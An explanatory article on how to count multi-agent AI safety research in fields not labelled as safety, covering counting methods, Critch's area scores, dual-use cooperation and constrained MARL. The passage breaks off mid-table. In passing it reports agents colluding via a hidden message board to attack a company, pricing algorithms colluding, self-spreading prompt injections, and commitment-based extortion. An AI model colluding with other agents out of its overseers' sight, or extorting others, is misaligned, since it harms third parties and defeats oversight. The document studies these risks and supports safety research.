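# Counting multi-agent AI safety research in papers not labelled as safety

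## What is being counted and how papers are counted

Multi-agent safety is research on preventing harm from interactions among AI systems, such as conflict, collusion or cascading failure. Much of the relevant work comes from fields that seldom use the vocabulary of AI safety, mainly multi-agent reinforcement learning, algorithmic game theory, mechanism design and agent security. Any count of multi-agent safety research depends on which papers from those fields it includes, and published totals differ widely as a result.

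In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and put none of them under multi-agent safety. They named relevant DeepMind papers that their search had missed. One of these, "Melting Pot 2.0", presents a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, but its title contains none of their search terms. They also list multi-agent safety among the areas that may progress slowly without outside funding, so a count of zero like this can affect funding decisions.

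### The neighbouring literatures

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), researchers train several agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The usual model is the Markov game. As *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) sets it out, the game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. Agent *i* looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes its expected total reward as large as possible:

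$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots \right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent *i* gets at step *t*, which depends on the state and on all agents' actions, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, a difficulty that *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) treats as characteristic of the field. A typical MARL paper is *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025), which is about training agents in games where the same joint policies are best for all of them.

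Algorithmic game theory is the study of strategic interaction with attention to computation, including how to find equilibria and how much selfish behaviour worsens the overall outcome. The best-known equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou wrote a typical paper in the field, on how much computation it takes to find a Nash equilibrium.

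In mechanism design, the designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz, for example, analysed the auctions in which search engines sell advertising alongside keywords.

Agent security research studies attacks on AI agents and systems of agents, and defences against those attacks. A typical paper is Lee and Tiwari's 2024 work on self-perpetuating prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that one agent reads and passes on to the next. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) mentions this paper as early work on how bad behaviour spreads through a population of agents.

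### What multi-agent safety covers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, according to whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

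Conflict occurs when agents have different but overlapping goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes not only wars and lawsuits but also boats depleting a fishery when they would all have done better by catching less. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested language models on managing shared resources of this kind, and even the most advanced kept them from collapse only 54% of the time.

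Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually secret and at someone else's expense. After German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

The equation above does not distinguish cooperation from collusion. Agents that learn to act together for a higher joint reward have succeeded if they are playing a team game, but the same behaviour in a market is a failure. This complicates counting papers, because a method that helps agents coordinate may both reduce miscoordination and make collusion easier. There is some practical support for this concern from an incident in which OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. Anderson classed it as collusion in a setting meant to keep the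 agents independent, and reported that OpenAI believed training the agents to work under an orchestrator had played an important part.

Hammond and colleagues also excluded any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, such as the general problem of aligning one system with its developers' intentions. Their seven "risk factors", conditions that can lead to failure whatever the agents' objectives, include network effects, through which a small error can spread from agent to agent, and security. By this standard, multi-agent safety includes Lee and Tiwari's self-spreading instructions but not an attack that tricks one agent working alone.

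### Ways of finding the papers

The easiest way to find a field's papers is a keyword query. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a review of failures in AI coding assistants, searched titles and abstracts for 25 terms, including "safety", "alignment", "attack", "robust", "reliable" and "harm". The list suited that subject, but it would work badly for finding multi-agent safety papers because it lacks "collusion", "cooperation" and "equilibrium". The University of Edinburgh's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Surveys* lists 27 surveys from 1999 to 2021, and none of their titles contains any of the 25 terms, though one of the surveys is about coordination problems. The same list would pick up *Centralized Adaptive Sampling* because its title contains the word "reliable".

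Citation clusters do not depend on vocabulary. An algorithm groups papers by the links between their reference lists, and the analyst decides which groups belong to the field. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, compared this with other methods for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They used a map of more than 120,000 clusters and treated a whole cluster as AI research if most of its classified papers were about AI. They tested the methods on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, which should all count as AI research. The clusters identified 76% of these papers, and a keyword list of 104 English terms identified 50%.

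The majority rule classifies a paper by its neighbours, so a study of collusion among AI agents that sits in a cluster of auction papers would drop out of a safety count. The count also depends on which clusters the analyst chooses. When Toner and Acharya (2022) applied CSET's map to safety in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, they chose robustness, interpretability and reward learning.

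In human sorting, people read each title and abstract, sometimes the whole paper, and assign it to a category. Readers can recognise a subject under an unfamiliar name, but they need rules for doubtful cases. Delaney and colleagues gave each paper the single category that fitted best. They placed debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, under human feedback, although they noted that collusion between the systems would defeat it. Readers also do not always apply the rules in the same way. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes statistics on research, had staff label 2,806 articles as AI safety or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, a second group labelled 256 of them independently and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

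A language model can classify more papers than a team of people could easily read. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify every paper accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 on, 55,794 in all (NeurIPS 2026 had yet to take place). The model marked 2,328 as AI safety and placed 45 of those under multi-agent safety. The prompts and the model's reasoning for each paper are public, so others can check individual decisions. But the model was given only titles and abstracts, so it could not identify a paper on learning in games that discusses collusion only in its last section.

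Most counts combine these methods. Delaney and colleagues, for example, gathered part of their material by keyword search, sorted it by hand and then used a language model to check the categories.

### Measuring the errors

Every method misses some relevant papers and wrongly includes others. For example, if a collection of 1,000 papers contains 50 relevant ones, and a search returns 60 papers of which 40 are relevant, the search has missed 10 relevant papers and wrongly included 20.

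| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not found | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant papers that the search finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of papers found that are relevant, here 40 of 60, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant papers that the search finds, here 20 of 950, or about 2.1%.

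The search in the table returns 60 papers, while the true number is 50. It wrongly includes 20 papers and misses 10, and these errors partly cancel out. A total can therefore be nearly right even when a third of the papers counted do not belong.

Counts are less accurate for rare subjects. If the same search covers 10,000 papers that still include only 50 relevant ones, and recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, it finds the same 40 relevant papers plus 2.1% of the other 9,950, which is about 209. The total is about 249, five times the true number, and precision falls to 16%. Multi-agent safety papers are a small part of any large collection, so even a low false-positive rate can make a count of them far too high.

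A classifier's precision on one set of papers may not hold on another. ETO trained an AI safety classifier on labels from its staff and reports 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall. The labelled articles came partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, where relevant papers are common. Relevant papers are much scarcer across AI research as a whole, so the classifier's precision there is probably lower.

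### Corpus, counting rule and denominator

Counting papers requires a corpus (the full set of papers a study selects from) and a counting rule (the test for including a paper). Calculating a share also requires a denominator. Changing any of these can change the result even when the underlying research is the same.

The three-conference corpus behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* leaves out workshop papers, preprints and reports, where, according to the post, much safety work appears. It also leaves out the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, a main outlet for algorithmic game theory and mechanism design. The choice of conferences affects which topics make up a category as well as how many papers it contains. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a count of safety and ethics papers, found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while the work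 at two AI ethics conferences is spread across governance, participation and accountability. A corpus can also change while keeping the same name. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that the organisation removed Web of Science, a large commercial source, from its collection and revised its classification of research fields at the same time.

ETO's *How we define AI safety* normally counts research on AI systems that can coordinate with "humans or other non-AI agents". Its list of included topics doesn't mention coordination between AI systems, though the list does not claim to be complete. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* gives mechanism design and cooperative AI as example topics of "multi-agent alignment". A paper on auctions between AI agents would therefore fit easily into the second scheme but has no obvious place in the first. Methods of identifying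 AI research in general also disagree. When Schoeberl and colleagues applied four such methods to 72 million publications, at least one method selected about five million, but all four agreed on only 595,000.

The share of papers that are about multi-agent safety depends on the denominator. The 45 multi-agent papers in the LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* are 1.9% of its safety papers and 0.08% of all the accepted papers it covers. Shares from different studies are harder to compare, because the definitions of safety and the years covered also differ. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research, under a broad definition that included bias and explainability. The LessWrong post classed fairness and explainability separately, yet found a higher share for safety, 4.2%. Its denominator was papers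 from three selective conferences rather than the whole AI literature, and its data ran to 2026, when safety made up 8.3% of accepted papers, up from 0.3% in 2019.

Dividing a count from one study by a total from another gives a figure with no clear meaning. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, authors at American organisations produced 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Dividing the 45 conference papers by that number gives 0.08%, but ETO's corpus contains many articles from outside the three conferences, and nobody has sorted those for multi-agent safety by the rule used for the 45 papers.

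## Arguments over when an unlabelled paper counts as safety research

The best counting rule depends on what the count is for, and people with different purposes have reached opposite conclusions about the same fields. The five main options are to judge a paper by its label, its authors' stated motivation, the problem it addresses, its likely effect on risk, or its authors' affiliation and funding.

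### Five counting rules

Under the label rule, a paper counts if its title, abstract or keywords present it as AI safety or alignment research. Two people applying this rule will almost always agree, and it leaves the decision to the authors, who know their own work best. But it excludes every unlabelled paper. An economist who studies collusion between pricing algorithms has little reason to use the words "AI safety" at an economics conference, so the paper is not counted, however useful it is.

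The motivation rule admits papers that state, in any words, an aim of preventing harm from AI. The economist's paper counts if its introduction mentions harm to consumers from the algorithms. The rule also separates people who are working on a danger from people whose work happens to touch on it. But a statement of motivation is easy to write. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of the standard tests used to measure AI safety, warns that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. Theorists often give no practical motivation at all, so the rule excludes many of their papers.

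Under the problem rule, a paper counts if it studies any of the harms that multi-agent safety covers, whatever its author's motives. A result on why self-interested agents exhaust a shared resource is just as useful for preventing this if its author was thinking about fisheries. The rule's weakness is its breadth, since Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict alone would include a large part of game theory. Requiring the agents to be AI systems narrows the field, but a theorem about "players" applies equally to people, companies and software.

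The effect rule, which counts a paper if it is likely to reduce risk, comes closest to what funders and governments want to know. But nobody can observe a paper's effect on risk when the paper is published, so the person counting has to predict who will use the result and for what. Informed people make very different predictions.

Finally, a paper could count because its authors work on a safety team or a safety funder paid for the research. This test is fairly easy to apply and suits anyone who wants to know where money and staff are going. Its main flaw is that it counts a team's good and bad work equally and leaves out relevant work from elsewhere. Ren and colleagues use "safety by association" to describe the habit of labelling research by safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety by default, even when it is close to an ordinary capabilities paper.

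Mixed funding is another difficulty, because anyone using the funding rule has to decide whether one safety funder among several is enough. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark, or standard test, of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, is an example. Two of its authors, Emanuel Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer, thank the Cooperative AI Foundation and a fund of the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Others had support from the AI Safety Fund and the German research ministry.

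### One abstract with three endings

An invented abstract makes the differences easier to see:

> Ten agents trained by reinforcement learning draw on a shared stock that renews slowly. Each agent's reward depends only on what it takes, and agents trained in the usual way exhaust the stock. We let each agent give up a little of its own reward to penalise another. The agents learn to punish overuse, the stock survives, and total reward rises by 40%.

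One version of the abstract ends with "The method could help warehouse robots share charging stations and fill orders faster." Another ends with "The method could help prevent conflict between AI systems that serve different owners." A third version leaves out this last sentence.

| Counting rule | Faster warehouse robots | Preventing conflict between AI systems | No motivation given |
|---|---|---|---|
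| Label | Out | Out, if read strictly | Out |
| Stated motivation | Out | In | Out |
| Problem addressed | In | In | In |
| Likely effect on risk | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Affiliation or funding | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors |

The experiment is the same in all three versions, but under the motivation rule one sentence determines whether the paper counts as safety research. The label rule is a little less clear than it looked, because a lenient reader might accept "conflict between AI systems" as a label even though it isn't the phrase "AI safety".

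The problem rule also leaves some room for argument. The agents in the abstract have separate rewards, so the experiment is about conflict. But if one company owns all the warehouse robots, it can give them a common goal, and the conflict disappears. Someone judging by the intended application might therefore leave the warehouse version out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an agenda for the field, predicts that much research will deal with such cases of pure common interest and calls for more on mixed motives, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise.

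### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch applied something like the effect rule to whole fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a November 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Critch scored ten areas by how much they help to prevent risks from AI at least as bad as human extinction. Preventing such risks is a narrower goal than AI safety, which also includes the safety of self-driving cars. It also differs from alignment, which Critch defines as getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants.

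Critch gives each area three kinds of score and calls them entirely subjective. Helpfulness covers all the likely uses of new research, so harmful uses can lower the score. Educational value is what a researcher worried about extinction would learn from working in the area. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is necessary, and an area can be fashionable and still neglected.

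Critch also classified each area by the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems it applies to. The six types, with the number of people first, are zero/single, zero/multi, single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. MARL is zero/multi because it can involve many AI systems and no people. None of the ten areas is single/multi. The last column of the table gives the helpfulness scores of a commenter who disagreed and admitted making them up on the spot from intuition.

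| Area | People/AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 (forecast) | Commenter's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 | 5 |
| MARL | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Minimising side effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 7 |
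| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 | 9 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 | 3 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 | 6 |

*All scores are out of 10.*

Critch rates MARL only 2/10 for helpfulness because he expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger society. He finds MARL projects most promising when they get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts that also harm people. But even these projects could make it easier for machines to cooperate or collude in ways that exclude humans. People might then gradually lose influence, and machines that are better and faster at cooperating might eventually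 replace them.

The educational score is much higher, at 6/10, because researchers working on MARL see directly how hard it is to get a system of many agents to behave well. Critch forecast that MARL's neglect score would fall from 4/10 in 2020 to 0/10 by 2030, as it became a more popular way to generate training tasks for learning algorithms. That forecast covers MARL as a whole, so MARL research on safety could still remain scarce, especially as Critch did not expect the field to become more civic-minded.

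Computational social choice uses algorithms to model and carry out group decisions, based on information about individuals. Critch gives it 7/10 for helpfulness and includes topics in mechanism design and algorithmic game theory, even if the researchers would not describe their work as computational social choice. To justify the high score, Critch predicts that companies will sell AI systems that reliably serve their users, and that these systems will therefore spread widely. Society would then become too complex and fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms accountable. Someone must work out in advance what rules those algorithms should enforce, and Critch considers computational social choice the most mature part of computer science for doing so.

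Research of this kind could also help before such systems arrive. AI companies can more easily dismiss a demand from governments or the public if nobody knows how to meet it. Researchers can show that a demand is reasonable by publishing even partial solutions early. Critch regards this as the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety.

These scores would make a poor rule for counting individual papers, and Critch did not offer them as one. Counting every area that scored above 5 would include all of mechanism design, even auctions for advertising, and exclude every MARL paper on preventing conflict. Game theory would be only partly included, because Critch also lists it under agent foundations (the study of what agents are and how they decide), which scored 3/10. The scores also concern extinction-level risks, so a low score is no reason to exclude a paper on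 price collusion from a broader count of multi-agent safety research.

### Replies to Critch

Sammy Martin, a commenter whose own research was on learning agents and voting, questioned the boundary between MARL and computational social choice. The MARL projects that Critch favoured try to find mechanisms, such as voting rules, that produce cooperation. Martin asked whether this work was also computational social choice, and therefore a higher priority by Critch's own standard. If so, the same paper could belong to an area scored 2/10 or to one scored 7/10.

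The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was surprised by how large the gap was between computational social choice and other areas, including MARL, and would have ranked them differently. Christiano's main objection was that existing institutions might be adequate. If each AI system reliably serves a person or organisation, those systems can take part in markets and democracies as people do now. Christiano agreed that improving such institutions is important, but thought computer scientists may not be the best people to do it.

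Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier and might speed up its destruction. AI systems also have to fit into society, which requires them to be transparent and visibly fair.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, defended preference learning and robustness, two of the areas that Critch had scored lowest. Shah argued that most demands on AI companies will be for properties that are hard to define, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers need a way to train a system towards the right behaviour, which preference learning can provide, and a way to make sure the behaviour holds up in new conditions, which is the aim of robustness research. Both areas should therefore help even on Critch's own theory. Shah thought the underlying disagreement was about the relative size of the risks, and was much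 more optimistic than Critch that society would handle governance problems without special effort.

The commenter with the rival scores disagreed with Critch most about preference learning, giving it 8/10 where Critch gave it 1/10. Within multi-agent work, they differed most on computational social choice, which Critch scored 7/10 and the commenter 3/10. They differed little on MARL, which Critch scored 2/10 and the commenter 1/10. A count based on likely effect would exclude MARL as a field under either person's scores, but would include mechanism design under only one person's.

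Another commenter, Raemon, noticed that a low score in Critch's table can mean either that an area is not very helpful or that it is both helpful and harmful. Agent foundations scored 3/10 for the second reason. A count has the same limitation, because it can only include or exclude a paper that could do great good or great harm.

### The dual-use problem

Critch's concern about collusion is part of a wider problem. Many of the skills agents need to cooperate are dual-use, meaning they can also serve harmful purposes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of an introductory course, discusses commitment, reasoning about other minds, and punishment.

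A numerical example shows how the ability to make binding commitments can support both cooperation and extortion. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. If the first agent can bind itself to cooperate only when the second does, the second must choose between 3 and 1, so it cooperates. But the first agent could also bind itself to destroy 4 units of another agent's property unless that agent hands over 2, in which case the victim does best to comply.

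Reasoning about other minds can help agents understand one another's needs or deceive one another. Punishment can sustain a social norm or support extortion. In the invented abstract, agents learned to penalise those that took too much from a shared stock. The same method might let sellers punish one that refused to join in fixing prices.

The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that no clear-cut technical line separates cooperation from collusion, so someone applying the effect rule cannot classify a paper from its method alone and has to consider where the agents will operate and who might lose. *CoopEval* warns that cooperation may be harmful if the agents disregard everyone else, and recommends using the research with caution. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Critch's post, went further and suggested that if individual AI systems are badly aligned, it might be better for them to be bad at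 coordinating.

The usual answer is to favour research that helps safety more than it helps harm. *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, a talk abstract from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues for concentrating on skills that reliably improve social welfare. On another page, the foundation separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and calls for measures that tell desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. A paper on making agents more inclined to keep fair agreements would be easier to count as safety research than one on making them better negotiators. However, the foundation concedes in its course that it is not yet clear what this kind of selective progress would look like in practice.

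The essay *Cooperative AI* defines the field by the purpose of the research. It argues that other parts of AI are developing capabilities such as bargaining anyway, so cooperative AI should study them and promote their beneficial side. On that view, the field includes a paper on when good bargainers turn to extortion but not one that makes agents better at bargaining.

### The case for a broad definition

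Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to defining AI safety by its connection to existential risk. They argue that this definition may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt existential risk against safety measures in general. In a review of 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, they found that the largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. They see AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that made aircraft and medicines more reliable, and they expect a broader definition to attract more people and funding.

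Their first argument applies well to multi-agent work. Many people who study auctions or learning in games have never taken part in debates about extinction, and a definition based on those debates would leave them out. The third is also relevant because a competition regulator can worry about pricing algorithms without believing that AI threatens humanity.

The comparison with engineering is harder to apply because it sets no clear limit on what counts as safety research. Robots that coordinate better may also collide less, so almost any paper on coordination could count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh avoided this by excluding papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. Their definition covers many kinds of harm, but they judged unlabelled papers by stated motivation. They would probably have accepted the invented abstract only in the version about preventing conflict.

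They did find some multi-agent research this way, such as a paper by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell on using formal contracts to help learning agents escape social dilemmas. In these dilemmas, choices that are sensible for each agent leave all of them worse off. But the review groups such work under methods for training agents, and none of its eight types of risk is specific to interactions between AI systems. Even a broad definition of safety can therefore leave multi-agent risks without a category of their own.

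### The case for a narrow definition

Ren and colleagues have the opposite worry, that a company could make a model more capable and present the result as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing". It is possible because more capable AI models do better on many tests, including safety tests. In their view, safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress in AI would have.

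To check existing benchmarks, they first collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They put these in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the direction along which the models differ most. Each model's position along it gives a single measure of general ability:

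$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This component accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, the team ranked the models by capabilities score and by performance on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The team treated correlations below 40% as low.

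Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms. But more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a benchmark on which higher scores meant less flattery had a correlation of −67%. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, also had a negative correlation. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would pass, and that researchers should measure the correlation instead.

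Critch and Ren et al. both discount work that would happen without anyone trying to improve safety. Critch gave preference learning a low score because companies already have commercial reasons to pursue it, and Ren et al. advise safety researchers to leave aside problems that larger models will probably solve.

The same principle applies to multi-agent research. Ren and colleagues discuss the argument that smarter AI systems will naturally be more cooperative, which draws on some sign of this in humans, but they decline to accept it without evidence. If the argument is right, a benchmark on which agents share resources might mostly measure general ability, and a higher score would count for little as safety progress.

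Their test is harder to transfer. It requires a decision about which direction is safer, and in multi-agent work this can depend on the setting. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on general ability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on how well copies of them learn to act together. The correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\,(1+1+0+1+1)}{5\,(5^2-1)} = 0.8$$

or 80%. If the agents are sharing a fishery, acting together is the safe behaviour, and the benchmark looks like another measure of capability. If they are competing sellers, acting together is collusion. The safety ranking is then the other way round and the correlation becomes −80%, which would make the same skill look like a danger that grows with capability.

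The test also requires a benchmark, and many unlabelled papers have none. A theorem about an auction produces no scores to compare across models. The general ability of chat models has little bearing on a MARL paper that trains small agents from scratch. A benchmark that tracks capability can still help researchers compare two safety methods on the same model, although Ren and colleagues doubt that they will use it only for that. The safetywashing argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a stated motivation, but it cannot be used to classify most unlabelled papers.

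### What funders of multi-agent safety accept

Recent funding calls show most specifically what people in the field currently consider part of it. On June 11, 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a $10 million call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for the call, covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, identity and reputation systems, and oversight methods. It includes several topics from the neighbouring literatures, such as detecting collusion and designing mechanisms that promote cooperation or prevent collusion among advanced AI agents.

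The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of exclusions, *Out-of-Scope Topics*, combines several counting rules. Work that mainly increases what agents can do, including their general ability to cooperate, needs a clear safety motivation. But stating a motivation is not enough. If the main contribution is a system that performs better at a task and the safety analysis is an afterthought, the work is out of scope "regardless of framing". In its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, the Foresight Institute, which funds research on emerging technologies, similarly asks applicants to show how their work will improve safety.

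The joint call also excludes simple games with no credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents, methods that require one party to control all the agents, and cooperation training evaluated only on individuals or pairs. All three versions of the invented abstract would probably fail these standards. The warehouse version has no safety motivation and may involve only one owner. The version about preventing conflict has the right motivation and problem, but its ten agents and shared stock are a simple game with no plan for applying the result elsewhere.

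A funding call still does not define the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* leaves out some topics because other programmes were already pursuing them, and it describes unequal access to capable agents as related to multi-agent safety but a separate agenda. Its selection criteria also include whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. That makes sense for awarding grants, but a company's work on preventing collusion between its own agents would be relevant to a count even if the company had strong commercial reasons to fund it.

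## Multi-agent reinforcement learning papers that address safety problems

Many multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) papers address safety problems, but the word "safe" in a title doesn't reliably identify them. MARL researchers mostly use the word for work on keeping robots and vehicles from colliding. Papers on why self-interested agents fail to cooperate are more relevant to conflict between AI systems, but they often aren't labelled as safety research.

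### Shared and separate rewards

Nearly all of this research uses the Markov game, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on the combination of all the agents' actions. The relationship between the agents' rewards determines which of the failures described in Hammond and colleagues' report can occur.

Conflict, as Hammond and colleagues define it, requires a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' interests partly overlap. In a team game, all the agents have the same reward, so they can miscoordinate but have no opposing interests. In a purely competitive game between two agents, the rewards always add up to zero. Any outcome that is better for one agent is worse for the other, which also rules out conflict in this sense.

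Mixed-motive games are hard to solve. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that most games of reasonable complexity have infinitely many Nash equilibria, and some are much worse than others. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to always defect. Another equilibrium is for each player to start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, which gives both a higher reward.

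*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) reports that multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is most tractable when the agents form a team or when two agents are pure opponents, and that most research on safe MARL is about teams. The part of the field that uses the word "safe" most often therefore mainly studies games in which conflict between the agents cannot occur.

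### Constrained MARL

In constrained or "safe" MARL, each step can produce a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 whenever two robots touch. The designer sets a limit $d$, and the agents look for a joint policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. A common way to enforce the limit is to combine the two using a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

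$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The agents first change their policies to increase $L$ while $\lambda$ stays fixed. The algorithm then adjusts $\lambda$ according to how far the cost is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Kushwaha and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as the price of breaking the constraint. Suppose the limit is 2 collisions per episode, the agents average 5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.3, which gives the agents more reason to avoid collisions in the next round. Once they average fewer than 2, $\lambda$ starts to fall.

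In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) explain why a solution to the combined problem must stay within the limit. If a policy breaks the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ can make $L$ as low as one likes, so such a policy cannot be the best. But the limit applies to the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause some crashes. The agents may also break the limit during training, before $\lambda$ has risen far enough.

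Gu and colleagues introduced two algorithms for this problem. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses a penalty of this kind. MACPO updates the agents one at a time, making the small change to each that most improves the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within its limit. In tests on simulated robots, where touching certain marked areas incurred a cost, both algorithms reduced costs almost to zero. Standard algorithms without the constraint often exceeded the limit, although one, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the new methods on every task.

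When agents share a constraint, it may also be unclear which of them should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing a large package towards an obstacle. If all three get the same penalty, they may stop making progress. It would be better for one to push sideways while the other two keep going.

Their algorithm divides the penalty according to each agent's influence. Whenever the worst violation so far increases by an amount $\Delta c$, the algorithm uses a model of the robots' movements to calculate $z_i$, a measure of how strongly agent $i$'s action at that moment affects the violation over the whole episode. Agent $i$ then receives the cost

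$$c_i = N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{z_1 + \dots + z_N}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. If three robots have influences of 4, 1 and 1 and the violation grows by 0.6, their costs are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the team's total penalty does not change.

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with Gu and colleagues' two algorithms and with MAPPO, a standard MARL algorithm that optimizes only reward. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the robots completed the package task.

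| Algorithm | Reached the goal, one obstacle | Avoided contact, one obstacle | Did both, one obstacle | Did both, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
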